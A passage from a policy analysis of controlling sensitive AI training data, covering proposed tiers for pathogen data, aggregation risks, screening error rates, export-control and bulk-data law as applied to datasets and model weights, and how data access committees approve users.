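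All four restricted tiers concern viruses, so data on bacteria and toxins falls into BDL-0, even data on anthrax. Pannu explains that anthrax doesn't spread between people and responds to antibiotics, whereas a new pandemic virus could spread worldwide before anyone had a vaccine. Prioritising viruses is sensible for a scheme about pandemics, but the operator of a mixed pool has a wider range of threats to consider and shouldn't assume that BDL-0 data is safe.

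### Why the scheme covers only new data

The proposal applies to newly created pathogen data. Axios notes that no one can recall high-risk data once it reaches the open web. New measurements are easier to control because few people have them. They are also expensive to produce and require a laboratory and specialist staff.

This argument concerns whether data is public, but the rule depends on the data's age, and old data in a government pool can still be unpublished. Genesis draws on decades of records, some of which may be measurements that no one outside a laboratory has seen. Controlling those measurements would still work, but a rule that covers only new data would miss them. A pool operator would do better to exempt data that is already public and classify everything else by risk, whatever its age.

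Linking archived sequences to archived laboratory results also creates new data, which may belong in a higher tier than either source.

### Who classifies the data, and when

Under the proposal, the scientist who leads a project classifies the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool. A committee at the institution or in the region then reviews the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The most worrying types of experiment go to a proposed national Pathogen Data Board. Early classification matters because a team that waits until it has results may send them to collaborators or post them online before classifying them.

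Classification is difficult because the scientist has to do it before the results exist. For example, the line between BDL-3 and BDL-4 depends partly on whether a variant is more dangerous than natural strains, and a team may not know this until it has finished measuring. Someone should therefore check the initial classification when the data arrives.

RAND, a US research institute, has a procedure for deciding what biosecurity research to publish that could be adapted to sort data by risk. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) asks project leaders to assess the hazard when they write the proposal, within eight weeks of starting, and at the end of the project. Reviewers then compare the final answers with the initial ones. For a data pool, the final assessment could take place when the data is deposited, with another after any major curation.

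Scientists also have a reason to choose a low tier. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia who serves on promotion committees writes that these committees reward openly shared code and models but would give little credit for a controlled release. They probably treat data the same way. A scientist who picks BDL-0 gets a citable public dataset and avoids the paperwork. The committee that reviews tier choices should therefore check a sample of BDL-0 decisions as well as the cases that scientists refer to it.

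### Does a model learn what its data describes?

The tiers are based on the assumptions that a model needs data on viruses that infect humans to become good at predicting or designing them, and that measurements of what viruses do matter more than sequences alone. The evidence is stronger for the first assumption.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that controls like those in the BDL proposal could work on the viruses they cover, with little effect on others, because their models lost ability mostly on the viral families withheld from them. However, the separation was incomplete, since further training on measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the largest filtered model's original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another.

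How well a model can apply what it learned from other proteins to viruses seems to depend on the property it is predicting. In the two largest models, filtering harmed predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of viral protein stability, probably because stability follows physical rules common to all proteins, while fitness depends more on the virus and its host. This is mildly encouraging for the BDL scheme, because the properties in its upper tiers resemble fitness more than stability.

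The evidence for ranking measurements above sequences is weaker. The exclusion experiments withheld viruses altogether instead of removing only the measurements, so they can't show that BDL-3 data contributes more than BDL-1 data. Bloomfield and colleagues also cite a result that counts against that ranking. After further training on viral sequences alone, a genome model became better at predicting which virus variants escape immunity, so BDL-1 data improved an ability that the scheme associates with BDL-3.

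Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme would need revising if models could generalise well enough from sequences alone. They describe the tiers as "a vocabulary and set of hypotheses", and want governments to reassess them regularly. The obvious revision would be to move some sequences to a higher tier, but that would hinder disease tracking, for which public health laboratories routinely share viral sequences. Before governments do this, researchers could train matched models on sequences alone and on sequences plus measurements, then compare them on the properties named in each tier. Restricting the measurements would do little good if they barely improved the models' performance.

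### Outbreaks and the COVID-19 objection

The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because public health agencies and vaccine developers need the data immediately. The same Virginia academic otherwise praises the scheme, but in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) doubts that this exemption would have worked quickly enough in early 2020.

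The first genome of the COVID-19 virus became public on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this data would probably have belonged in BDL-3 or BDL-4. An expert panel would have had to recognise a serious outbreak to release it, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and the panel might not have been meeting yet.

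The main reply is that the proposal includes the exemption for this situation. Approved researchers would also keep access to restricted data, so a vaccine company that already had approval could have continued working while the panel deliberated. This reply is weaker for the many laboratories that start work on a virus only when an outbreak begins, since they would have to apply at the busiest time.

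Pannu's account of the vaccine work supports both sides. She told The Cognitive Revolution that designing the vaccine on a computer was fast, and that trials, regulation and distribution took much longer. But a week's delay before the design stage could still have delayed every later stage by a week. She also said that the designers knew which viral protein to target because of earlier research on the related SARS virus. An exemption for ongoing outbreaks would not have helped that research after SARS stopped spreading. Quick approval of legitimate researchers between outbreaks may matter more for preparedness than the exemption.

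The delay itself looks fixable. Governments could define a trigger in advance, such as a health ministry's report of a cluster of severe cases from an unknown virus, and lift restrictions automatically for a fixed period. The panel would then decide only whether to end the exemption early or extend it. Too loose a trigger would release data for outbreaks that soon fade. Data published during an emergency stays public afterwards, so every exemption permanently removes some of the data on a dangerous virus from the scheme.

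### False alarms when dangerous data is rare

Even a good classification rule produces many mistakes when dangerous datasets are rare. Suppose a pool receives 10,000 datasets, of which 20 are dangerous. An automated check catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

dangerous datasets found = 20 × 0.90 = 18

false alarms = 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200

share of flagged datasets that are dangerous = 18 / (18 + 200) ≈ 8%

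The check misses two dangerous datasets and flags about 218, with about eleven harmless datasets flagged for every dangerous one. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever harmless datasets far outnumber dangerous ones. The next table shows the same check applied to a different pool.

| Datasets checked | Dangerous | Found | Missed | False alarms | Flagged datasets that are dangerous |
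|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 200 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 48% |

The last row shows the value of asking an easy question first. If depositors can reliably say whether a dataset concerns viruses, and only 1,000 datasets do, the check produces about 20 false alarms instead of 200. RAND's form similarly lets a project leader who answers "no" to the opening question about information hazards skip the questions that follow it. But a careless or dishonest "no" removes the dataset from further examination.

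Flagged datasets need a human reviewer. If each one takes a specialist two working days, the 218 flagged datasets take 436 days, or about two full-time reviewers for a year. Reviewing all 10,000 datasets by hand would take 20,000 days. But if all 10,000 arrive when the pool opens and the operator promises decisions within 20 working days, it needs about 22 reviewers. Few institutions have 22 people who understand both virology and machine learning, so an operator that guarantees fast decisions must stagger deposits, pay for temporary specialists or accept rushed reviews.

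Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they confirm 90% of the dangerous datasets and clear 95% of the false alarms. About 16 dangerous datasets and 10 harmless ones then remain restricted, and four dangerous ones have passed the screening. The owners of the 10 harmless datasets have good grounds for appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want appeals to go to a neutral body, partly because researchers have found it difficult or impossible to challenge decisions about access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health.

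However, appeals correct only decisions that were too strict. The owner of a wrongly restricted dataset has reason to complain, but no one is likely to appeal against a decision to open a dataset. Reviewers who hear only about the times they were too strict may become more lenient, especially when most of the cases they see are harmless.

Random audits of the unflagged datasets would do little to correct this. Only two of the roughly 9,780 are dangerous, so an audit of 500 has about a 10% chance of including either. A better method is to insert test cases whose correct tier is known, using harmless descriptions in place of real hazardous data, and count how many the check and the reviewers catch.

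### Harmless datasets that become sensitive together

Because of the aggregation effect, a combination of datasets may need a higher tier than any of its parts. The false-alarm example does not cover this, since it treats danger as a property of each dataset. For example, an aircraft depot might deposit a log of its spare parts orders, and an engineering office might deposit a table of which part failures ground which aircraft. The log looks like routine accounting and the table like ordinary maintenance advice, but together they could show how many military aircraft were unable to fly on a given day.

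The same can happen across BDL tiers. A hospital's records of how ill its patients became are privacy-sensitive but would probably count as BDL-0, and a public health laboratory's viral sequences would be BDL-1. If both use the same sample numbers, someone can link each virus to the illness it caused. The linked dataset could fall under BDL-3, because that tier includes sequences with information about what the virus does. The definitions therefore cover the linked dataset, but the scientists who classify the data each see only their own part of it.

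Even checking every pair of datasets at deposit isn't feasible. A pool of 10,000 contains nearly 50 million pairs, and the same 2% error rate would produce about a million false alarms.

Screeners can shorten the list by looking for datasets that are easy to link. Two tables are usually much easier to combine if they share sample codes, part numbers, coordinates or precise times. Removing or coarsening these identifiers can reduce the risk, but it also makes the data less useful for legitimate research. Screeners can also classify a combination when a user requests it or a curation team creates it. They then have a specific set of datasets to judge instead of millions of possibilities. The platform's operator is better placed to do this than the data's owners, since only the operator can see everything a project has requested.

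*Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) argues that scattered collections of US biological data harm both science and national security. But scattered data in incompatible formats is also harder to assemble into harmful combinations. Programmes that make the formats compatible need a deliberate control to replace this accidental protection.

Genesis had not solved the problem by May 2026, when Grisham listed it among the programme's remaining challenges. On the same slide, Grisham warned that federation will work only if it enables "holistic workflows across boundaries". Such workflows make the platform useful, but they also give rise to the aggregation effect. AI agents make the problem harder because they can search a catalogue for complementary datasets much faster than a person could.

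Users also combine data with models. *From capability uplift to capability governance* describes AI for biology as a stack of layers, including data and models, and argues that the relevant question for biosecurity is whether combining them produces new speed, scale, access or autonomy. On this view, a combination of datasets that was safe to release last year might need a higher tier once a better model can use it.

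US classification rules already cover the aggregation effect. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that they do not reveal separately. Officials can use this authority only if they notice the compilation. When the order was issued, an analyst usually had to assemble one on purpose, but a training run can combine thousands of datasets without anyone considering how they relate.

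### Nuclear, materials, cyber and imagery data

Outside biology, the closest US equivalents to BDLs are legal categories for government information. The 2009 order sets three levels based on how much disclosure could harm national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. It applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it forbids classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a separate system for unclassified information that still needs protection, such as certain technical drawings and personal records. CUI has many categories but does not rank them by danger.

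These systems mostly address what an adversary could learn by reading a document, whereas BDLs address what a model could learn from training on a dataset. The two risks often coincide, but a large set of routine measurements might reveal nothing important to a reader and still teach a model a great deal. Officials can't close this gap just by inventing a CUI category, because CUI covers only information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy already protects. Genesis has the same gap because its founding order relies on legal categories of this kind.

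| Field | Existing US categories | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Restricted Data; Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information | Unclassified simulations and measurements that become sensitive when combined |
| Materials | Controlled technical information; export-controlled information | Civilian test results that help a model design materials for weapons |
| Cyber | Classified information; CUI on weaknesses in information systems | Privately held datasets that pair software flaws with working attacks |
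| Imagery | Classified images; licence conditions for commercial satellites | Labels that turn ordinary images into training data for targeting |

Nuclear data has the most developed system. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, unless the government has removed it from the category. No official has to decide this first. Like BDLs, the category depends on the information's subject and applies from the start, but it also has decades of detailed classification guides. A nuclear tier scheme for AI could keep these rules and focus on unclassified data. Matched training runs could show whether collections of unclassified reactor or materials data improve a model's performance on weapons-related tasks, though the test questions and results might themselves need to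 be classified.

Materials data is harder to sort because the same property, such as how an alloy behaves at high temperature, can matter to both a turbine maker and a missile designer. A risk tier that included every heat-resistant alloy would cover much of civilian engineering, so a workable scheme would probably have to name a few performance ranges with mainly military uses. Export-control lists already contain thresholds like these and could be a starting point.

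A dataset that links software flaws to working methods of attack would be the rough cyber equivalent of BDL-3, while a bare list of flaws would belong in a lower tier. Unlike a viral genome, a software flaw becomes less dangerous once most users have installed the fix, so each tier would need an expiry date or a regular review. Data on old flaws could still have some value, because a model may learn general methods of attack from it.

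Since 2020, US rules for licensing private imaging satellites have placed them in three tiers, based partly on how easily someone could get similar images elsewhere. The lightest conditions apply when foreign sources offer substantially the same images, and the strictest tier is for images available from no other source. This is close to the idea that a dataset contributes less when a developer can easily replace it. A pool could extend the system to thermal and battlefield images, but it would have to rate the labels separately, because expert labels for every aircraft in ten thousand public airfield photographs may be hard to replace even if the photographs are not.

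## When export-control law covers training data

Unlike the proposed tiers for pathogen data, export-control law is already binding. It restricts what people may send abroad and, in the United States, what they may show to foreign nationals at home. Governments developed it to stop the spread of weapons and the means of making them. Officials therefore start from an item, such as a missile or a thermal camera, and work back to the information someone needs to make or use it. Data unconnected to such an item usually falls outside the law, even if a model might learn a lot from it.

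A 2026 analysis by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that many governments are unsure how to apply the international standards to algorithms, training data and models. US exporters can ask the government to rule on a particular dataset. Otherwise they have to apply tests that are more clearly suited to blueprints and manuals than to datasets.

### How control lists work

Governments use groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has about 40 member states and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, to agree on much of what to control. Each government then writes the controls into its own law. The EU's dual-use list is an annex to Regulation 2021/821. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods and some military ones. The State Department runs the International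 Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and other "defense articles".

The US dual-use list has subject categories such as sensors and propulsion. According to a university guide, UMBC's *Export Control Definitions and Commonly Used Phrases*, each category has separate groups for equipment, production and test equipment, materials, software and technology. A thermal camera would appear as equipment under sensors, and the information for making it would appear in that category's technology group. Training data is most likely to be controlled through these technology groups.

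The Wassenaar Arrangement defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". The US version lists photographs, tables, models and electronic media among the forms technology can take, so a dataset can qualify whatever its format. But the dual-use regulations don't cover information that isn't necessary for making, using or maintaining some item.

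Export-control law defines software as programs, so exporters would normally treat a folder of images as technology. SIPRI suggests that a trained model could be either. This matters because US controls on sharing with foreigners in the United States cover technology and source code but not compiled programs.

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood in August 2026, leaves technology for producing special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium) to the Department of Energy's export rules. A pool as broad as Genesis could therefore hold data under the rules of three departments, and its operator has to work out which department's rules apply before applying for a licence.

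### Data "required" for a listed item

Technology comes under control only if it is "required" for a listed item, which in US law means "peculiarly responsible" for the item's controlled performance. BIS gives the example of a product that is on the list only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. With methods A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach only 399 MHz, but adding D and E brings the product up to the listed speed. Only D and E are required, so A, B and C stay uncontrolled even though the manufacturer also needs them.

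This test resembles measuring a dataset's contribution by training a model with and without it, except that the contribution counts only if it helps the product reach the threshold. Suppose a control list covered systems that recognise at least 90% of armoured vehicles. A developer reaches 80% with public images, 86% after adding either of two private datasets, and 92% with both. By the reasoning in the BIS example, both private datasets are probably required, although neither is enough alone. The test can therefore cover the aggregation effect, but only if someone examines both together.

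The threshold in that example is invented, and exporters rarely have such a figure for an AI system. SIPRI suggests adding control-list entries for sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would make training data easier to classify.

Some military entries have no threshold. For certain military aircraft, BIS counts any technology peculiar to making them "for military use", however minor. The nuclear section of the EU (2025) list is also broad, covering technology "directly associated" with listed nuclear goods. That technology stays under control even when it also applies to unlisted goods, so a reactor dataset isn't exempt just because a civilian power station could use it.

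In biology, export lists and BDLs restrict different data. Anthrax bacteria are on the export lists, so some information about producing them needs an export licence, but the BDL proposal would leave anthrax data in its open tier. Data on a newly discovered virus could belong in BDL-3 without matching an entry on any export list.

### Software "specially designed" for a listed item

The US definition applies a separate test to software, which is "specially designed" if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for a listed item's performance, or if it is for use in or with a listed item. BIS illustrates the first condition with a garage-door opener. It could send a signal to an explosive device, but it isn't specially designed to do so because it lacks the range and advanced encoding of equipment made for that purpose.

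A model trained to find lost hikers in thermal video doesn't become specially designed for a weapon just because someone could mount it on one. Retraining it on labelled military vehicles could change that.

The definition also exempts general-purpose software, developed with no particular product or type of product in mind, and some software that its developers intended from the start for both listed and unlisted products. To use either exemption, an exporter needs documents from the time of development that prove what the developers intended. A pool could help by keeping its data cards, datasheets and approved project descriptions, although a description that mentions only a weapon would count against the exporter.

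Under the exemption for mixed uses, software that a contractor and a university build from a mixed pool may escape control if it is for both a listed thermal camera and an ordinary one, even though the same software built only for the listed camera would be controlled. The definition of "required" has no matching exemption, so the training data could still need a licence.

### Public data and basic research

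The US dual-use regulations generally don't cover data that anyone can obtain and pass on, whether it is on an open website, in a public library or in a subscription service open to any buyer. The official text, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, also exempts a "computer-readable dataset" or imagery sent to a journal, provided the sender intends it to become public if accepted. One exception is a computer file that is ready for a machine to use in making certain gun parts, which stays controlled even on the open internet. Regulators could in principle write a similar exception for hazardous biological data, but it would do little about copies already downloaded.

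The regulations also exclude technology that arises from fundamental research and is intended for publication. Fundamental research is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

The arms-traffic rules are stricter on both points. Under CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*, information available through some traditional routes, such as bookshops and public libraries, counts as public, but the general provision for release in any form requires approval from the responsible government agency. Posting a missile dataset online without that approval would therefore not free it from control under the general provision. The research exemption covers accredited US universities, which seems to leave out companies and national laboratories. The dual-use rules are more lenient towards the laboratories,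 whose scientists' work can still count as intended for publication when a federal agency or federally funded research centre reviews it before release.

EU law exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, which it defines as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". In a separate 2026 analysis of research designed for both civilian and military use, SIPRI found the basic-research exemption unclear and inconsistent. Official guidance suggests judging research by technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale of maturity, with work at the bottom two levels usually exempt. SIPRI notes that the scale may mean less when even early research is done with military uses in mind. Most people who train models in a mixed pool have a practical aim, so they would be unwise to rely on the basic-research exemption.

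### Catch-all rules on use and users

Unlisted data can still need a licence because of what the recipient plans to do with it. In international practice, as SIPRI summarises it, these controls cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. A table of ordinary alloy measurements might need no licence if it goes to a bicycle maker, but need one if the exporter knows the recipient wants it for a missile programme.

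Exporters' duties vary across the EU. The catch-all in Regulation 2021/821 applies when the authorities have told the exporter of a dangerous use. An exporter who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities. Article 4(3) also lets member states require a licence when the exporter has grounds to suspect one. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) lists 16 states with such rules, including Belgium, where they apply only in part. The 11 states not listed include Germany, France, the Netherlands and Poland. Two laboratories contributing to the same European pool could therefore receive the same suspicious request and have different legal duties.

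Project descriptions collected by a pool's operator are evidence of what the operator knew. The operator of an open archive may never learn why someone downloaded a file, but one who approved an application for missile research would struggle to claim ignorance. In the US, public data stays outside the licensing rules even when the use is worrying, although separate rules restrict Americans' own activities in support of weapons programmes.

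### Three example datasets

The results below are illustrative. An official ruling would depend on the exact data, its history, the recipient and the country's law.

| Test | Open satellite images of ports | Labelled thermal images of military drones | Test measurements from a missile component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the data required for a listed item? | Probably not | Possibly, for a system that detects or intercepts drones | Probably |
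| Is software made with it specially designed for one? | Probably not | Probably, if the developer builds it for an interceptor | Probably, if the developer builds it for missile work |
| Is it public or basic research? | Public, if anyone may obtain and share it | No, if users need clearance | Rarely |
| Could a catch-all rule apply? | Not under US licensing rules while it stays public | Yes | Yes, but the lists probably cover it already |
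| Likely result | No control | Control quite likely | Control |

The port images show ships and cranes, but nobody needs them to make or operate a listed item. Although they look public, they may not meet the US definition of "published", which requires freedom to redistribute, because commercial image licences often forbid buyers to pass the pictures on. This may not matter if the images aren't controlled technology, but it could once a defence contractor adds labels for a targeting system.

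Whether the drone images are covered depends on which item the exporter has in mind. Photographs of a drone's exterior are of little use for building that drone, but may be very useful for developing an interceptor that has to recognise it. The arms-traffic definition in eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* covers information required to design, develop or operate a defence article, and mentions photographs. A set made to train an interceptor's sensor plausibly qualifies, but a few unlabelled frames from a news broadcast would not.

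The missile measurements are the clearest case because the same definition covers information required for testing and modifying defence articles. However, both sets of US rules exclude certain telemetry (readings sent back from a craft), as defined in the space-related parts of their lists. A laboratory should check those definitions before deciding whether its recordings are exempt.

### Labelling and curation

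SIPRI argues that raw training data is not "inherently enabling". Developers usually have to structure, label, reduce and augment it first, and these choices reveal what they want the model to do. A million unsorted thermal frames might be useful for a wildlife survey or to an army. If someone has drawn a box around every tank and recorded its model, distance and camouflage, the frames are tied much more closely to a particular weapon system. SIPRI adds that many arms producers label their own data or commission it, which makes the link easier to establish.

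Judging data by its labels works well for imagery but less well for biology. The experiments with protein and genome models used raw, unlabelled sequences, and adding viral sequences still improved predictions about viruses. Labels are good evidence of a developer's intention, but the "required" test concerns what the data contributes, and unlabelled data can contribute a lot. An exporter who treated every unlabelled dataset as harmless would repeat the mistake of ranking data only by how alarming it looks.

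Curation also changes who should decide whether export controls apply. If a central data team links a laboratory's uncontrolled measurements to component designs and labels the failures, the laboratory's classification no longer applies. The data team should classify the resulting dataset, and the catalogue should record the date of that classification and the version the team examined.

### Foreign users and "deemed exports"

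Sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, called a "deemed export". Permanent residents and certain refugees generally do not count as foreign persons. Under the dual-use rules, the export is treated as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a researcher born in Iran later became a Canadian citizen and opens a controlled file in Tennessee, the rules treat the file as exported to Canada.

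CustomsMobile's *§ 120.50* reproduces a similar rule for technical data under the arms-traffic regulations. Under this rule, the export counts as going to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, so the same researcher's Iranian citizenship would matter. An operator that records only one nationality for each user can't apply both rules.

Under the BIS rules, looking at something or having a conversation can count as a release if it reveals controlled technology. Knowingly giving someone a password that will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same permission as handing over the data. A catalogue preview or a shared screen could therefore cause a violation, and an AI agent that summarised a controlled dataset for a foreign user probably could too.

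The law is less clear when a foreign user trains a model on controlled data without ever seeing it. An accuracy score alone may reveal nothing, but a user who receives the trained model might be able to recover controlled information from its weights. Operators who rely on this arrangement need an official opinion, because the definition of release was written for cases where people inspect or exchange information.

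The EU regulation has no general equivalent of the deemed export. It covers sending data abroad electronically or making it available to people there, and some technical assistance to visitors connected with dangerous uses. A foreign scientist could therefore read a dataset in Munich without an export taking place, but emailing it home would be an export.

### Why digital transfers are hard to police

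Customs inspections of physical goods don't detect a researcher copying a dataset to a foreign server. SIPRI notes that authorities have to rely on methods such as specialised audits and digital forensics, usually after the transfer. They also depend on exporters to recognise their own obligations, and some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

Encryption solves part of the problem. BIS does not count sending or storing unclassified technology as an export if it is encrypted end to end to an approved standard, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and the sender doesn't intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. This helps with backups and transfers between laboratories, but training normally requires decrypting the data. If a foreign cloud company runs the computer that does this and holds the key, the exemption no longer applies.

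A well-run pool is easier to police than ordinary research because it keeps a record of who opened which files. This advantage disappears when users may download copies, since the operator can prove that a file left the pool but not where it went next.

### When restricting data brings it back under control

Openly published data is usually outside export controls, so a laboratory that restricts a dataset for safety may bring it back under them. According to a note in the BIS text of the US Export Administration Regulations, technology from fundamental research becomes subject to the regulations once researchers or their institution decide to keep it restricted or proprietary. Similarly, universities that accept limits on publication do not qualify for the research exemption in the US arms-traffic rules.

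Ordinary pool agreements could bring training data under export-control law. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* warns its researchers that they lose their exemption from export controls if a contract or side agreement forbids foreign participants, lets a sponsor approve publications, or limits access to the results. Many of the conditions a cautious operator would attach to restricted data are on that list. A research group that signs a data-use agreement for biosecurity reasons could therefore have to check its students' citizenship.

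However, technology that is subject to the regulations but matches no list entry can still go to most recipients in most countries without a licence. Restricting a set of crop genomes would therefore change little in practice, whereas restricting information required to produce a listed pathogen could create licensing duties. Restricted information can regain its exempt status as the product of fundamental research once researchers have removed all the restrictions or the restrictions have expired. Data released during outbreaks under the BDL proposal could become exempt again in this way, provided the release is complete.

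The exemption allows some checks before publication, including a brief review to protect patents, a sponsor's check for its own proprietary information, and a voluntary US government review whose result the researchers follow. A university committee with the power to withhold a dataset is not on this list. Pool operators could reduce the problem by completing the hazard review before releasing low-risk data without conditions. Requiring free registration would probably leave BDL-1 data "published" if anyone could register and share the data, but a ban on sharing would put that status in doubt.

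Export-control law still creates a perverse incentive, because a scientist who posts hazardous dual-use data online may avoid licensing, while a colleague who restricts access to similar data takes on extra work. Governments could reduce this incentive by offering a general licence for approved users of restricted research pools, so that keeping data in a controlled system would take no more work than publishing it.

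### The Dutch influenza case

A Dutch case tested whether publishing a paper could require an export licence. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center had studied how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. The Dutch government held that the group needed a licence to send its manuscript to the American journal *Science*. Erasmus applied under protest, received the licence in April 2012 and then challenged the requirement.

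A district court sided with the government in 2013. It found that the research had a practical aim and so was not basic scientific research, and that the manuscript went beyond what was already public. In 2015, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set the judgment aside on procedural grounds without deciding whether such papers need a licence. The EU has since replaced the regulation then in force with Regulation 2021/821, which has the same two exemptions. SIPRI's complaint that the limits of basic research are unclear suggests that the problem remains.

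The case shows how European and American law differ. The EU exemption covers only information that is already public, so it does not cover a paper that has been written but not yet published. The US dual-use rules also exempt a submission that the sender intends to make public. Under the Dutch approach, depositing data in a pool could require a licence if foreign users can open it immediately, even if its owner plans to publish it the following month.

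### Controls on models and their weights

In January 2025, as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, BIS created a direct control on the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control exempted open-weight models. It covered some weights produced abroad in data centres with controlled chips, and further training did not remove a model from control.

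The threshold measured computing and ignored the training data. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each letter of training data, which for the larger version of Evo 2 gives:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

This is about one forty-fifth of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered a model of that size even if it had been trained on the most hazardous viral data.

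In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Pillsbury, another law firm, advised exporters to keep assessing their transactions against the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

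BIS seems to have formally repealed the framework in November 2026. Gayed (2026) reports the repeal in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter. The repealing rule appears to be the one described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The repeal should have ended the control on weights, although the announcement by BIS (2026) concerns remote access to chips and does not mention weights. The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. A pool that offers computing along with its data may therefore have to check where a user's parent company is based, even if all the data is public.

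Without a dedicated entry, weights can still come under the general tests for technology and software. Foreign developers may have to consider how much controlled US technology their own contains. US rules generally apply if the US share exceeds 25% of the value for most destinations, or 10% for a few embargoed countries. If a controlled US dataset worth $1 million goes into foreign technology worth $8 million, its share is 12.5%, so US rules would generally cover exports of the result to Iran but not to Brazil. For certain destinations, any amount of some US military technology is enough for the rules to apply.

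Applying this to a trained model would be awkward. It isn't obvious how to price one dataset's influence on the model's weights, and a dataset's price may have little to do with how much it contributes to what the model can do. The protein experiments showed that a tiny share of the training data can account for much of a model's ability to predict viral sequences.

The government can also act against particular models. On 12 June 2026, while it was not enforcing the weights rule, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the broader result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing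 requirement. Even if pool users find that their data is uncontrolled, the finished model may not remain available.

### The US rule on bulk personal data

Personal data, such as a patient's medical history, rarely counts as controlled technology because it is seldom needed to build a listed item. A separate US Department of Justice rule, issued in January 2025, covers some of this data. It bans or restricts deals that would give China, Russia and certain other countries, or people and companies linked to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The rule took effect that April, and auditing and other compliance duties followed in October.

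The rule uses volume where export law uses technical performance. The threshold is more than 100 people for human genomic data and more than 10,000 for health records. Removing names or encrypting the data does not avoid the rule. Transfers between the same parties add up over 12 months, so three deals covering 40 different people's genomes each would pass the genomic threshold:

3 × 40 = 120

This is a simple way to handle one kind of aggregation, but it works only because the harm depends partly on the number of people. It does not help identify two small datasets that become dangerous when combined. The rule also excludes pathogen-specific data embedded in human genomic datasets, so it doesn't fill the gap in controls on viral data. It exempts official US government business, including work under federal grants and contracts, so much of Genesis may be exempt.

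The two bodies of law also classify people differently. A Chinese citizen who works for an American university and lives in Tennessee is a foreign person under the deemed-export rules unless they have permanent residency or protected status. Under the bulk-data rule, anyone in the United States generally counts as a US person. The bulk-data rule may cover an American company's employee in Shanghai because they live there, regardless of how sensitive the technology is. Operators of a pool with both engineering and health data therefore need to know their users' citizenship, residence and employer.

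## Deciding which users and projects get access

Export-control law bars some recipients, but many applicants can legally receive the data they request, so someone still has to decide whether to grant access. The longest record of such decisions comes from medical research, where data access committees approve or refuse requests for restricted data about patients and volunteers. These committees mainly protect privacy, so their record is a better guide to running the process than to recognising a dangerous project.

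### The steps of an access decision

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) shares genetic and health data through its dbGaP database. In a statement about its access forms, NIH (2026) set out steps that any pool would need in some form.

Suppose a cancer researcher wants a collection of tumour genomes. She proves her identity by logging in with an account on NIH's grants system. Her application names her collaborators, describes the research and lists the datasets she wants. She also signs an agreement not to sell the data, pass it on or try to identify anyone in it. Her university's signing official, who can legally bind the university, reviews and co-signs the application. A committee of federal employees then decides whether to approve it.

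Approval lasts a year. To renew it, the approved user reports her publications and any security incidents. If she does not renew, she closes the project and declares that she has deleted the data, and the signing official verifies this.

NIH relies heavily on the applicant's university throughout the process. Its committee sees only the application, whereas the university knows whether the applicant works there and what her laboratory does. The institution's standing therefore matters a great deal, because a front company's signature would be worthless. Reviewers can judge whether a stated purpose is plausible, but they cannot verify it. When the project ends, NIH can close the applicant's account, but it must rely on the university's assurance that no copies remain.

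### Approving a person or a project

NIH approves access to dbGaP project by project, but its All of Us programme approves a person once and lets them use a whole class of data. Judd calls these approvals "data passports". Anyone who accepts the terms online can see aggregate data. To analyse individual records, a user also needs a verified affiliation, ethics training and a signed agreement.

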